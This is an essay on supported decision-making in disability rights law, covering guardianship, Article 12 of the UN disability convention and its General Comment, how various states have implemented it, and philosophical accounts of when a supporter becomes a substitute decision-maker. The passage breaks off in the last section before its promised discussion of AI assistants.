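# Supported decision-making: how disability rights law reconciles reliance on others with autonomy, and what its safeguards suggest for AI assistants

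## Guardianship, legal capacity and the idea of supported decision-making

Supported decision-making is an arrangement in which an adult with a disability keeps the legal power to make their own decisions and chooses other people to help. It developed as an alternative to guardianship, in which a court appoints someone to decide for the adult. It matters most to people with intellectual disabilities, dementia or mental health conditions, which disability lawyers call psychosocial disabilities. Its main legal basis is Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (the Convention), a 2006 treaty. States that join the Convention accept that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and agree to provide access to the support people may need to use it. Whether the Convention also requires states to abolish guardianship is disputed.

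### How guardianship works

In the United States, the law presumes that anyone eighteen or older can vote, sign contracts, make a will and choose where to live. Guardianship starts when somebody asks a court to set aside that presumption for a particular adult. *Beyond Guardianship*, a report from the National Council on Disability, the federal agency that advises the president and Congress, describes the procedure. The court hears evidence about the adult's capacity, and most states require "clear and convincing" proof, one step below the criminal standard. A judge who finds the adult incapacitated then appoints a guardian, who may be a relative or friend, a paid professional, or a public agency if the adult has little money. Some states require the guardian to file a care plan and an account of spending every year. Other countries use different names and procedures, but there too a public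 authority transfers decisions from the adult to somebody else.

How much the adult loses depends on the order. A guardian of the person decides matters such as where the adult lives, whom they see and what medical treatment they accept. A guardian of the property, called a conservator in some states, controls money, benefits and real estate. A limited guardianship transfers only the rights named in the order, while a plenary guardianship transfers all of them. The National Council on Disability's *New federal research examines guardianships of people with intellectual developmental disabilities* (2019) lists, among the rights at stake, the rights to marry, vote, choose friends, seek work, drive and consent to medical procedures, including sterilisation or abortion. The Council also found evidence of a "school-to-guardianship pipeline", in which young people with intellectual and developmental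 disabilities enter guardianship as soon as they come of age, before anyone has explored a less restrictive form of help.

A guardian makes decisions for another person under one of two standards. Under the best interest standard, the guardian mainly considers the person's safety and wellbeing. Under substituted judgment, the guardian tries to make the decision the person would have made, based on the values and preferences they express now or expressed earlier. The US National Guardianship Association recommends substituted judgment as the general rule.

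The National Council on Disability estimates that about 1.3 million Americans live under guardianship. Critics call it "a kind of civil death", because the person can take part in society only through someone else. Many guardians see it as protection. An attorney at a public guardian agency asked the Council's interviewers what would happen if a person who reads at a second-grade level signed a contract and sold a house. The worry is fair, and a supporter who goes through the contract with the person beforehand addresses part of it. The remaining question is who should bear the consequences of a bad decision. Advocates of supported decision-making answer that disabled adults should be as free as other adults to take risks and make mistakes.

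### Legal capacity and mental capacity

Courts and legislatures have usually justified guardianship by inferring that a person who cannot weigh a decision should not have the legal power to make it. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, the expert body that monitors the Convention, rejected that inference in *General comment No. 1* (2014), its interpretation of Article 12. The Committee's argument depends on distinguishing mental capacity from legal capacity.

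Legal capacity has two parts. Legal standing is the ability to hold rights and duties, and a person relies on it when registering to vote or applying for a passport. Legal agency is the power to act on those rights with legal effect, for example by signing a contract, selling a house or consenting to surgery. States deny disabled people legal agency more often than legal standing. For example, a law may allow a disabled woman to own a house but disregard her attempt to sell it. Married women were once in much the same position, which the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone called "civil death". *Article 12 CRPD* (2018), a chapter in the Oxford commentary on the UN's disability convention, notes that the UN's convention on discrimination against women was the first of its human rights treaties to use the term "legal capacity".

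Mental capacity means a person's decision-making skills. These vary between people, and they also depend on the decision and the surroundings. A man may manage his weekly shopping but struggle to understand a tenancy agreement, then follow it well enough when a friend reads it aloud with him at home.

Most legal systems make legal capacity depend in some way on mental capacity. The crudest approach is based on status, where a diagnosis alone is enough to remove a person's power to decide. Under an outcome approach, a person loses that power when their decision seems unreasonable. The functional approach, which is increasingly popular, tests how the person reaches a particular decision. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 of England and Wales, for example, a person cannot make a decision if they are unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their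 decision. Supporters argue that functional tests respect autonomy because the assessor considers one decision at a time and examines the person's reasoning instead of the choice.

The Committee objects to all three approaches. It rejects the functional one because states apply such tests to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and because assessors presume that they can accurately judge the inner workings of another person's mind, then withhold a basic right from anyone who fails. The first reason applies even where nobody is prejudiced. *Article 12 CRPD* points out that people who depend on services make many of their choices in front of professionals, who can start proceedings, while other people's poor decisions go unnoticed. Bach and Kerzner, writing for the Law Commission of Ontario, add that many people without disabilities could not show that they "understand and appreciate" the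 complex operations and financial transactions they agree to. Nobody asks them to, but a person with an intellectual disability is tested when someone questions whether they can sign a lease or open a bank account.

The second reason is weaker. Judgments about another person's mind can be uncertain and still have some value, and anyone assessing whether a supporter has manipulated a person must make them too.

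The Committee holds that people who have difficulty with a decision are entitled to support, and that the state may not take the decision away because of that difficulty. This position does not assume that everyone decides equally well. States may still restrict legal capacity for reasons that apply to everyone on the same terms, such as bankruptcy or a criminal conviction.

### What Article 12 requires

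Article 12 has five paragraphs, none of which uses the words "guardianship" or "supported decision-making". The first reaffirms that disabled people have the right to recognition everywhere as persons before the law. The second obliges states to recognise that disabled people enjoy legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, and the Committee reads this as covering agency as well as standing. The third requires states to provide access to the support disabled people may need in exercising their legal capacity. The fourth requires safeguards against abuse, which must, among other things, ensure respect for the person's "rights, will and preferences". The fifth requires states to ensure that disabled people can own and inherit property, control their own finances and obtain loans and mortgages like anyone else.

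The Committee supplied the missing vocabulary. It contrasts supported decision-making with substitute decision-making, and it identifies a substitute regime by three features:

- the law removes legal capacity from a person, even for a single decision;
- someone other than the person can appoint the decision-maker, and can do so against the person's will;
- the decision-maker goes by what he or she believes to be the person's objective best interests, instead of the person's own will and preferences.

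The original 2014 text joined the three features with "and". The Committee's *General comment No. 1 (2014), Corrigendum* (2018) replaced it with "or", so any one feature is now enough. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *CRPD corrections and updates*, a legal commentary on the change, treats it as a true correction that made the wording match what the Committee had always meant. The change matters in practice because a guardian who follows substituted judgment does not rely on objective best interests, so a state could have argued that such a guardianship fell outside the old definition. The new wording covers it because the court has still removed the person's legal capacity.

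### What supporters do

In supported decision-making one or more trusted people help a person to make, express or carry out a decision. The person chooses the supporters, controls how they help and has the final say. The work varies with the person and the decision, but most of it falls under five heads:

- explaining information, for instance by putting a doctor's letter into plain words;
- setting out the options and what is likely to follow from each;
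- helping the person to reason, by asking questions or recalling how a similar choice turned out;
- interpreting communication, where the person uses few words or none and only those who know him or her well can read the signs;
- helping to carry out the decision, by filling in a form, telephoning an office or going along to the bank.

The Texas Legislature's *Supported Decision-Making Agreement Act* (2015) provides a standard form for supported decision-making agreements. The adult names a supporter and marks the areas in which they want help. The supporter may collect records, help the adult understand the options and tell others what the adult has decided.

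The Convention's notion of support is wider than this. The Committee counts sign language interpreters, banks that explain accounts in understandable language, peer support, independent advocacy, and advance plans that record people's wishes in case they later cannot communicate them. It also requires that people be free to refuse support and to change or end the relationship at any time. Support must cost them little or nothing, and the state must help those who have no friends or relatives to turn to. Needing a great deal of help must not prevent someone from getting support, and access must not depend on a test of mental capacity.

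Texas does not meet the last of these conditions. Its supported decision-making agreements are only for adults whom the law does not consider incapacitated, and an agreement ends if a court-appointed guardian takes office. The people who have the most trouble deciding alone may therefore be unable to use these agreements.

Disabled people have described what they want from support in similar terms. More than 600 people with intellectual disabilities, relatives, advocates and professionals from over 40 countries discussed the right to decide for Inclusion International's report *Independent But Not Alone*. One of the main findings was that independence does not mean being alone. The participants came through a campaign for that right, so the report is better evidence of what the movement is asking for than of what disabled people in general think.

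### Where the practice came from

Earlier UN documents accepted guardianship and tried to regulate it. The General Assembly's 1971 declaration on people with intellectual disabilities even described having a guardian as their right. Disabled people, their families and local organisations developed the alternative, supported decision-making, and some forms of it were in use well before the Convention.

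In British Columbia, Canada, citizens and community groups pressed for a law that would let adults appoint helpers without first losing their rights. Their campaign led to the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia's *Representation Agreement Act* (1993), which took effect in February 2000. The Law Commission of Ontario counts it among the first legal regimes for supported decision-making in the world. From the start, the scheme combined supporting adults' decisions with making decisions for them. According to Family Support BC's guide for families, *Representation Agreement* (2022), a representative helps the adult manage their affairs and, if necessary, makes decisions for them.

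Sweden took another route in 1995, when people with psychosocial disabilities founded a service of personal ombudsmen in the southern region of Skåne. The Council of Europe's *Personal Ombud Programme* describes the ombudsman as a skilled professional, usually a lawyer or social worker, who works only for the client and takes no part in the work of psychiatric or social services. Many people who use such a service already live in their own flats or in group homes but, as Zero Project's *Personal Ombudsmen Enhance Self-Determination* (2019) explains, mostly have limited control over their lives there. An ombudsman can help them decide what they want and then press the authorities for it.

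Both strands fed into a wider argument when a UN committee negotiated the Convention between 2002 and 2006. Disability organisations formed a joint caucus at the committee's first meeting. Canada proposed that an independent authority should be able to appoint a representative for a person it found unable to exercise legal capacity even with support. Many states liked the proposal, but the caucus fought it. *Article 12 CRPD* reports that, late in the talks, the chair asked whether there were really no extreme cases that called for a guardian. The caucus replied that support "ranges from zero to 100 per cent". The chair asked whether 100 per cent support was not simply substitution. The caucus's representative answered that the aim was to avoid legitimising guardianship, and that a need for 100 per cent support would become 99, then 98. This answer expressed a hope about how support would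 develop, but left open what to call the arrangement while the supporter is doing everything. The negotiators settled on a text that does not explicitly permit or forbid substitute decision-making.

Guardianship is still more common than supported decision-making. Israel reformed its guardianship law in 2016, yet the International Disability Alliance's *IDA's Compilation of CRPD Committee's Concluding Observations* (2023) records 70,843 guardianship orders there in 2022, compared with about 1,500 appointments of supporters by May 2023. The Alliance's *Article 12 CRPD* (2025) shows that in 2025 the Committee was still concerned about the large number of people under guardianship in Finland.

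### One decision under both systems

Daniel, an invented example, is twenty-eight and has an intellectual disability. He lives with his parents in Texas and is wondering whether to take a room in a shared flat near his job.

Suppose first that a court has found Daniel incapacitated and made his mother guardian of his person and property, with full powers. Under the Texas Legislature's *Rights, Powers, and Duties Under Guardianship* (2011), she has the right to establish his legal domicile and to manage everything he owns. Daniel can tell her that he wants to move, and a good guardian will listen, ask what attracts him about the flat and perhaps agree. An aunt or a social worker can help him make his case, but his mother decides. The lease needs her signature, and the rent comes out of money she controls. If he leaves anyway, she can call the police. According to Texas Public Law's *Tex. Est.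 Code Section 1101.151*, a full guardianship order must carry a prominent notice that officers may use reasonable efforts to enforce the guardian's choice of domicile.

Now suppose that Daniel has no guardian and has signed, in front of two witnesses, supported decision-making agreements with his sister and a friend from work. His sister finds out what the room would cost and how the move would affect his benefits. The friend goes with him to see it. The three of them talk through whether he should stay at home, take the room, or ask the landlord for a trial month. Daniel is worried about the evenings but not about cooking, so they work out whom he could ring. His sister tells him she would rather he stayed with their parents.

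Daniel takes the room and signs the lease, and his signature is the one that binds him. His sister can email the landlord for him, but she cannot accept or refuse the room in his place. In the standard form in the Texas Legislature's act, he declares, "My supporter is not allowed to make decisions for me." Texas Health and Human Services' *Appendix III, Legal Authority to Make Decisions* (2019) confirms that a supporter has no authority to decide on the person's behalf. His parents may argue with him but cannot veto his decision. Their only remaining legal route is to ask a court for guardianship, though on the Committee's reading of Article 12 that route should not exist. If the court appointed a guardian, the agreements would end.

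A court in Newport News, Virginia, heard a real dispute of this kind. Jenny Hatch, a woman with Down syndrome, wanted to live with her friends Kelly Morris and Jim Talbert, and her parents sought guardianship over her. Her side argued that supported decision-making would help her more. The judge refused the parents' petition, according to a Virginia state government report, but found that Hatch needed a guardian. He held that he had to take her wishes into account, and he appointed the two friends for one year to help her become more independent. Disability Scoop's *Woman With Down Syndrome Prevails In Guardianship Dispute* reports that advocates hailed the ruling as a victory. Hatch got the home she wanted, but by the Committee's definition she spent that year under a substitute decision-making regime, because the court had transferred part of her legal capacity to her friends.

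## Whether anyone may lose the power to decide as a last resort

The Committee reads Article 12 as ruling out even a one-year guardianship like Jenny Hatch's. The Convention does not bind the United States, which signed it but never ratified it. Most governments that have joined the Convention disagree with the Committee. They accept a duty to offer support but want to keep the power to appoint someone else to decide when support fails.

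### The Committee's case for abolition

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants states to abolish guardianship, conservatorship and mental health laws that permit forced treatment. A state that offers supported decision-making but keeps guardianship as a last resort does not comply. States must start immediately, because the Committee holds that "progressive realization", the rule that lets states phase in costly social rights, does not apply to Article 12. The duty to respect people's decisions continues in a crisis. Support must not depend on a test of mental capacity, so a state has to find another way to judge how much help a person needs.

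A state that wants an exception for people who truly cannot decide needs a way to identify them. Suppose a woman with early dementia wants to give half her savings to a neighbour. Under the status approach, her diagnosis is enough to stop her. Under the outcome approach, the size of the gift is treated as evidence that she cannot decide. Under the functional approach, an assessor asks whether she understands what she would be giving away and can weigh the consequences. The Committee rejects all three, but most of the argument is about the functional approach and the two objections to it: that it is used in a discriminatory way, and that it assumes an assessor can see into another person's mind.

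### Whether a functional test must discriminate

The law professors Loper and Petersen (2021), in *Legal Capacity and the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*, accept that the status approach should be abandoned but defend a reformed functional test. They argue that the Committee interprets indirect discrimination too broadly by asking only whether a rule that looks neutral falls more heavily on a protected group. Human rights bodies usually also ask whether the rule has an objective and proportionate justification. People with intellectual disabilities may fail a driving test more often than other people, for example, but the test is still lawful if it is a reasonable way to keep the roads safe and examiners apply it fairly.

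Loper and Petersen object to part of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 of England and Wales, which applies its functional test only to people whose difficulty deciding comes from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. They compare this to a law that makes only people with certain impairments take a driving test. They prefer Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, which has no such threshold. The Irish act presumes that every adult has capacity unless they fail, even with support, a four-part test much like the English one.

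Their other example is jury service, from which the Committee says states may not exclude anyone because of their decision-making ability. Loper and Petersen reply that some people with dementia cannot remember the evidence long enough to deliberate, and that a juror in a personal crisis may be unable to concentrate on it. Either problem endangers the defendant's right to a fair trial. This is a good argument for testing people who decide about others, but it applies less to people who decide about themselves.

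The comparison with driving also has a weakness, because every would-be driver takes the test, while only people whose competence someone has doubted have to take a functional test of legal capacity. Removing the diagnosis from the statute does not change whom relatives, banks and doctors tend to doubt. Loper and Petersen are right that an unequal effect alone does not prove discrimination, but a government would still have to justify the test, and whether it can depends partly on how well assessors use it.

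Research on the Court of Protection, which rules on mental capacity in England and Wales, raises concerns. Scholten, Weller and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights and Mental Health*, summarise several studies. One searched the court's capacity rulings for neuroscientific and psychological measurements and found a standardised measure of mental capacity in only one case. Another found that "insight" played an important part in a substantial share of rulings, although the Mental Capacity Act does not mention it and no ruling defined it. A third examined the scales clinicians use to rate insight. Most score whether patients agree with their diagnosis and comply with the recommended treatment, so a patient can appear to lack capacity just because she thinks her psychiatrist is wrong.

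These findings support the Committee's second objection as an account of current practice, but they do not show that a better test is impossible. The legal scholar Peter Bartlett, whose article Scholten and colleagues also summarise, argues that parts of capacity law can be made to fit the Convention.

### The cases that governments have in mind

Many governments recorded their disagreement when they ratified. Australia declared that it would allow substitute decision-making only where necessary, "as a last resort and subject to safeguards". Ireland went further by reserving the right to use such arrangements even if Article 12 turns out to forbid them (Mental Capacity Law and Policy reproduces the reservation). Loper and Petersen know of no state that has objected to these declarations. They consider most of them compatible with the treaty, but not Egypt's, which denies disabled people the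 capacity to act at all.

The legal argument for a last resort starts from Article 12's requirement that safeguards respect a person's "rights, will and preferences". Loper and Petersen take "respect" to mean serious regard, which is more than taking a wish into account but less than always obeying it. Because the phrase also includes rights, they think a state may have to weigh a person's wishes against their life or health. They give the example of someone on a hallucinogenic drug who wants to harm himself now but wants to live in the long run.

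The drafting record does not settle the matter. *Article 12 CRPD* cites an analysis that found no state had explicitly called for abolishing surrogate decision-making, but notes that Mexico and Lebanon argued against it at one session.

*Mental Capacity, Dignity and Human Rights*, a book that defends substitutes as a last resort, uses three cases to illustrate the problem:

- Alex is thirty and has an intellectual disability. He refuses dental treatment out of a fear that goes back to childhood abuse, and counselling has not helped. Without treatment he will lose all his teeth, and good food is one of the great pleasures of his life. He seems to believe that his teeth will get better on their own.
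- Sesha, the daughter of the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, loves Beethoven and forms deep relationships. She cannot speak, and it is hard to know how much she understands.
- Jess is seventy-six and has advanced dementia. Her son keeps her locked in the laundry under the house, where the police find her malnourished and soiled. She does not object, and she has always favoured him over her other children.

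The book treats autonomy as one good among others. It argues that when an adult cannot make a decision even with support, others can still respect that person's dignity, and that doing so may require a substitute to decide.

For cases where nobody can find out what a person wants, such as Sesha or a patient in a coma, the Committee's defenders point to its requirement that decisions follow the "best interpretation" of the person's will and preferences. Someone else still has to act on that interpretation, so much of the remaining dispute is about whether to call them a supporter or a substitute.

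Alex's case is harder because he can say what he wants. The Committee insists on the right to take risks and make mistakes, and an adult without a disability who is terrified of dentists is allowed to let his teeth rot. Alex's refusal seems to depend on a false belief, but many other people hold false beliefs about their health and nobody treats them by force.

Jess's case is the hardest for the Committee's position. The police can arrest her son under laws that protect everyone, which gets her out of the laundry. But suppose she then asks to go back to him. Adults without disabilities are free to return to relatives who have abused them, so equal treatment would seem to allow her to do the same. Anyone who finds that intolerable has a reason to want someone else to be able to decide for her as a last resort.

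A mental health crisis raises a different problem. People who write an advance plan, or advance directive, may choose when it takes effect, but the Committee does not accept a finding of mental incapacity as the trigger. Suppose a man with bipolar disorder asks, while well, for hospital treatment during his next manic episode even if he refuses it at the time. The episode comes and he refuses. If doctors respect his refusal, the directive fails in the situation he wrote it for. If they follow the directive, they need a reason to prefer his earlier instruction, and the obvious reason is that he cannot decide competently now. Scholten and colleagues summarise a review that found high interest in such directives among people with bipolar disorder, and benefits that included less coercion.

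Disabled people do not all agree with the Committee. *Article 12 CRPD* quotes Anne Plumb, a critic of the official line within the psychiatric survivors' movement, as saying that "the issue for me is not intervention as such" but its nature and consequences. It also notes that people with dementia, perhaps the largest group affected in industrialised countries, seem to have had little part in the negotiations.

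### Competence tests as a protection against supporters

Scholten and Gather (2018) argue that the Committee's reading has six adverse consequences for people with mental disabilities, and propose combining decision support with competence assessment. The commentary *Combining Supported Decision-Making with Competence Assessment* (2021) responds to Peterson, Karlawish and Largent, who favor supported over substitute decision-making for people whose impairments change over time. It presents the combination as protection against undue influence.

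Such a check might help a woman with dementia who relies on her nephew to explain her affairs and, with his support, signs her house over to him. If the law recognises her signature whether or not she understands the transfer, he only needs to get her to sign. The more she depends on him, the weaker her signature is as evidence of what she wants. Under a combined model, an assessor would ask whether she can, with support, understand and weigh the transfer. If she can, it goes ahead, however unwise it looks. Otherwise, somebody with a legal duty to her decides.

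The Committee's side would probably reply that this puts the burden on the wrong person, because the nephew has behaved badly but his aunt loses her power to decide. To detect undue influence, the Committee looks for signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation in the dealings between the two. It also requires a procedure for third parties to challenge a supporter who seems to be ignoring the person's will and preferences. According to *Conceptualising 'Undue Influence' in Decision-Making Support for People with Mental Disabilities*, the Mental Welfare Commission of Scotland, a public body, similarly recommends approaching undue influence through areas of law unrelated to disability. A court could then cancel the transfer because of what the nephew did, as it could for any other victim.

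Evidence also suggests that capacity tests are poor at detecting influence, so they fail to protect people who pass but are being exploited. In interviews reported in *Mental capacity assessment in the multi-professional real world*, a clinical psychologist described people who pass every part of the English test but are "still being ripped off". Another psychologist said that assessors learn the statutory list by rote and overlook coercion because it is not on the list.

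However, this reply does not cover every case. A nephew may sincerely believe that the transfer is best for everyone and kindly talk his aunt into it, without threats or lies. None of the Committee's signs need be present, even if she cannot understand what she is signing. A procedure for challenging supporters works only if somebody notices and complains, which is unlikely when the supporter is the only person she sees. A competence test can show that a person is exposed to influence, but not that anyone has exploited this. Failing the test would therefore make more sense as a reason to examine the supporter's conduct than as the sole ground for removing the person's legal power. The Committee might object to that too if only disabled people's transactions received the extra scrutiny.

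### What states have done

Few states have abolished guardianship, and even those have kept or revived parts of it. In 2018, *Article 12 CRPD* identified no state that had ended substitute decision-making entirely. At the Convention's twentieth anniversary in August 2026, the UN's deputy human rights chief, Awa Dabo, described only "first steps" in Peru, Colombia, Costa Rica and Spain, according to UN Geneva's *Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Commemorates the Twentieth Anniversary* (2026).

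Later laws can weaken a reform, as in Costa Rica. In findings compiled by the International Disability Alliance, the Committee credits the country with abolishing curatorship, its form of guardianship. But in 2019 the legislature repealed the article that recognised disabled people's legal capacity, and a 2023 mental health law revived the role of "guarantor", which the Committee fears could come to resemble the old curator. Andorra abolished guardianship in 2022 but still lets courts impose a curatorship on people who "require this kind of support".

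A larger group of states has added support but kept substitute decision-making, and some of them offer very little support. Disability Insider's *UN disability rights committee publishes findings on 5 nations* summarises the Committee's August 2026 conclusions on countries including Lithuania and Chile. The table lists these alongside earlier findings.

| State and year of findings | Where the law stands | The Committee's main concern |
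|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica, 2024 | Abolished curatorship | Later laws may bring it back |
| Andorra, 2023 | Abolished guardianship | Courts can impose curatorship |
| Austria, 2023 | Reformed its law in 2018 with disability organisations | Many people still have court-appointed or statutory representatives, and local support services are lacking |
| Belgium, 2024 | Intends assistance to come before representation | Judges still select administrators, and guardianship is reportedly growing |
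| Canada, 2025 | Has well-established support models | Every jurisdiction keeps substitute regimes |
| Finland, 2025 | Offers a supported decision-making service | The service is narrow, and local guidelines can limit access to it |
| Lithuania, 2026 | Runs a pilot support scheme in some regions | Thousands of people live under full or partial restrictions |
| Chile, 2026 | Allows courts to declare disabled people legally incapable | No support system meets the Convention's standard |

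Arrangements described in law as support may still give the person little control. The Committee found that courts in Israel appoint supporters on the basis of the person's best interests, and that measures Azerbaijan described as support included substitute decision-making. The number of supporters in a country is therefore a poor measure of how far it has moved away from guardianship.

Slovakia's draft civil code keeps the best interest principle and restrictions on legal capacity, and the Committee has asked Slovakia to remove them. It has also warned Lithuania, where reform proposals are under discussion, against a new form of guardianship that reproduces the old one.

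### Whether the Committee's strictness has slowed reform

Loper and Petersen think the Committee has made reform less likely. A government that replaces full guardianship with something much narrower can expect criticism for whatever it keeps, so a cautious government may conclude that it is easier to do nothing. The Committee has criticised even Canada and Australia, which lead the field in supported decision-making. Loper and Petersen's main example is Hong Kong, which has been bound by the Convention since 2008. Hong Kong's 2018 report to the Committee barely covered legal capacity and omitted the number of adults under guardianship.

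The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Hong Kong's government may have had other reasons for inaction. Loper and Petersen themselves note that public demand for substitute decision-making laws has grown in the Asia-Pacific region as its population ages. Austria, Germany, Andorra and Belgium all passed reforms after the Committee published its interpretation in 2014. Each kept some form of substitute decision-making and drew criticism, which was predictable but did not stop the reforms. We cannot tell from these cases whether the four countries would have gone further if the Committee had been more lenient.

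Strictness may also have helped. *Article 12 CRPD* argues that the mere possibility of a ban has forced defenders of guardianship to re-examine what they had taken for granted. The Australian Law Reform Commission blamed Australia's own declaration and recommended withdrawing it because it came from "conceptual confusion that is impeding reform".

Loper and Petersen would let states build up support gradually, provided that they repeal tests based on diagnosis at once and treat substitute decision-making as a narrow last resort under regular review. The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities has not moved in that direction. Its general comments do not bind states, and Germany told it in 2014 that not even "a substantial minority" of states shared its draft interpretation of Article 12. In its 2025 findings on the European Union, the Committee asked the EU to clarify whether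 it accepts the general comments as authoritative.

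## Telling support from substitution when the supporter does most of the work

The Committee and the governments that disagree with it both need a way to tell a supporter from a substitute. This is easy when a sister finds out what a rented room would cost and her brother signs the lease. It is harder when the brother uses no words, and his sister reads his choice from his face, thinks through the consequences and tells the landlord. The Committee's three marks of a substitute regime (loss of legal capacity, appointment by somebody else, and decisions based on objective best interests) describe the legal arrangement and are not enough to determine who made a particular decision, because a supporter can do nearly all the thinking for someone who keeps full legal capacity.

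### Two ways of following someone's wishes

A decision does not belong to a person just because others do what that person wants. The philosopher Daniel Groll shows why in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012), using two hospital patients, Bob and Carl, who both need a surgically placed feeding tube and refuse it. Bob, who has had a stroke, understands the procedure and thinks it is not worth the risk. Carl is confused about where he is, poorly understands the risks and benefits, and holds conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor. He has never been able to make medical decisions, so he has left no earlier instructions, and someone else must decide for him. Suppose this substitute decides against the tube because Carl so clearly does not want it.

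Both men go without the tube because they refused it. But Bob's refusal has the force of an order. His doctor may try to change his mind, but as long as he refuses, she is not allowed to decide by asking whether the tube would be good for him. Groll calls such a will "structurally decisive" because it excludes considerations about the person's good instead of outweighing them.

Carl's refusal is part of the evidence about what is good for him. Forcing surgery on him might do more harm than the tube would do good, especially if the treatment needed his continuing cooperation, as dialysis does. Groll thinks it may also be good in itself for Carl to shape his own life, even though he falls below the standard for making medical decisions. If these considerations outweigh all the others, Carl's will is "substantially decisive", meaning that it settles the matter only because his substitute decision-maker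 gave it enough weight.

In another version of Bob's case, the doctor weighs his wishes against his health, concludes that surgery would be bad for him, and tells him she has decided against it because he does not want it. Bob gets what he asked for, but he can fairly object that the decision was not hers to make. Who decides can also affect the outcome. If Carl had minded the surgery less, his substitute might have approved it, whereas Bob's refusal in the original case would have stood however mildly he expressed it.

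*Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect* (Barclay 2024) uses this distinction to separate support from substitution, replacing Groll's "substantially" with "substantively". In supported decision-making, once a person has had enough help to decide, their will is structurally decisive and nobody else has a decision to make. In substitute decision-making, somebody else decides, even if they follow the person's wishes exactly.

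Many modern guardianship laws therefore still count as substitute decision-making, however much weight they give the person's wishes. Barclay's examples include a 2019 act in Victoria, Australia, which requires guardians to carry out the person's wishes as far as they reasonably can, unless serious harm would follow. Ireland's 2015 act lets an adult appoint a co-decision-maker to make decisions jointly with them. The co-decision-maker must go along with the adult's wishes unless serious harm is reasonably foreseeable, so the adult's will is structurally decisive only outside that exception. Likewise, if Daniel's mother were his guardian and let him take the flat because he very much wanted it, the decision would still be hers.

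The test has two limits. It concerns how others treat a wish once it exists, so a supporter could plant an idea in someone's head, then follow it as that person's instruction, and pass Barclay's test despite what might be undue influence. The test also depends on the supporter's reasoning, which outsiders cannot see and learn most about when the two disagree. A supporter who carries out a choice she argued against has shown that the person's will was decisive, but this evidence is missing if the two have never disagreed.

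### A scale of support

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities says that the "type and intensity" of support will vary, and that even the most intensive support must follow the person's will and preferences. It does not rank the types of support. The table orders some common forms by how much the supporter contributes, and gives the kind of evidence that could still show that the choice is the person's own.

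| Form of support | What the supporter contributes | Evidence that the choice is the person's |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-language information | Clearer wording | The person explains the choice |
| Notes, reminders and company at appointments | Memory and organisation | The person recognises the facts and chooses |
| Talking through the options | Questions, comparisons, likely consequences | The person sometimes rejects the supporter's view |
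| Interpreting speech or signs that few people understand | Translation | Others who know the person read the signs in the same way |
| Reading wishes from behaviour | An account of what the behaviour means | The person accepts or resists consistently over time |
| Working out a decision from someone's life and values | Nearly all the reasoning | Only what the person said and did earlier |

A person may need help communicating a decision without needing help making it, and vice versa. A man with severe cerebral palsy may know exactly what he wants but depend entirely on the one friend who understands his speech. That friend is only translating. A talkative woman who repeats whatever her supporter last suggested needs no help to communicate, yet the choice may hardly be hers. The Committee's rule that people must be able to get support even if their communication is "understood by very few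 people" protects the man but does little for the woman.

An interpreter can be wrong or dishonest. The philosophers Wasserman and McMahan, in *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status*, mention the dispute over facilitated communication, in which a trained helper assists people with autism or other conditions in typing. People disagree about how to test who wrote a message, but they agree that it cannot be the assisted person's own if it contains something she could not have known. A bank or court could also check the interpreter by asking about something the person knows and the interpreter does not.

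The most developed account for people who use no words is Bach and Kerzner's paper for the Law Commission of Ontario. They distinguish intention, a goal or plan that someone has communicated, from will, which shows in what a person seeks and avoids. Someone who cannot form or convey a plan may still seek safety or draw back from pain. Bach and Kerzner quote Audrey Cole, whose son Ian has a profound intellectual disability. Ian stops to listen to birds and resists unfamiliar medical procedures. When his father was in intensive care, Ian reached out and stroked his father's arm, which he would not usually do without prompting.

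Bach and Kerzner propose a very low threshold for exercising legal capacity. An individual meets it if one other person who knows them can reasonably ascribe will or intentions to their actions and fit these into a coherent life story. They argue that the law should then treat the resulting decisions as the individual's own, even if others carry out the transactions.

This would include people whom every conventional test excludes, but it relies heavily on one witness. If only Ian's mother can say what he wants, nobody can tell when she is mistaken. Her interpretation would be easier to trust if it were supported by a second person who knows him well and whom she did not choose, though many isolated people have no such person.

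### Best interpretation of will and preferences

In the most extreme cases, nobody may be able to find out what the person wants. The Committee says that when "significant efforts" to find out have failed, decisions must be based on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than on the person's best interests. It does not explain how to arrive at that interpretation.

*Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'* (Skowron, 2019) traces the quoted phrase to a submission by the Canadian Association of Community Living, which argued that some interpretations are better than others even when none is certain. The Committee's version is puzzling because it seems to ask people to interpret something they have been unable to find out. One solution, which Skowron draws from the legal scholars Anna Arstein-Kerslake and Eilionóir Flynn, is to separate a person's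 particular wish from their wider values. Perhaps nobody knows what a woman in a coma thinks about a new operation, but her friends may know that she discharged herself from hospital twice and always said she wanted to die at home.

Skowron points out that people interpret one another this way all the time. "Do whatever you like" can express a boss's trust, a patient's resentment or a lover's irritation, and listeners work out which from what they know of the speaker. He therefore reads the Committee's call for best interpretation as a request to continue this ordinary practice even when it becomes difficult, and not just as an emergency procedure.

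He also warns against equating the "best" interpretation with the most accurate one, because interpreting people changes them. If a supporter offers a man who has always lived in an institution a weekend in a flat, he may develop a preference he never had before. If she keeps telling him that he could not cope, he may come to want to stay, and she could then report that wish with perfect accuracy. Skowron would judge the process as well as the answer. He thinks the process should respond both to the truth about the person and to the rights that the Convention sets out in detail. Where nobody can determine a person's will and preferences, the Australian Law Reform Commission would also let the relevant human rights guide the decision.

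Whether best interpretation is still support depends on the evidence. The friends of the woman in a coma have something close to an instruction, and if they refuse the operation because of it, they are carrying out her will. But Barclay describes a man she calls Steve, who is blind and has a profound intellectual disability. Eating is the one thing that clearly gives him pleasure, but he is losing the ability to swallow and often chokes. His doctor says he must have a feeding tube, which would probably save him from choking to death but would take that pleasure away.

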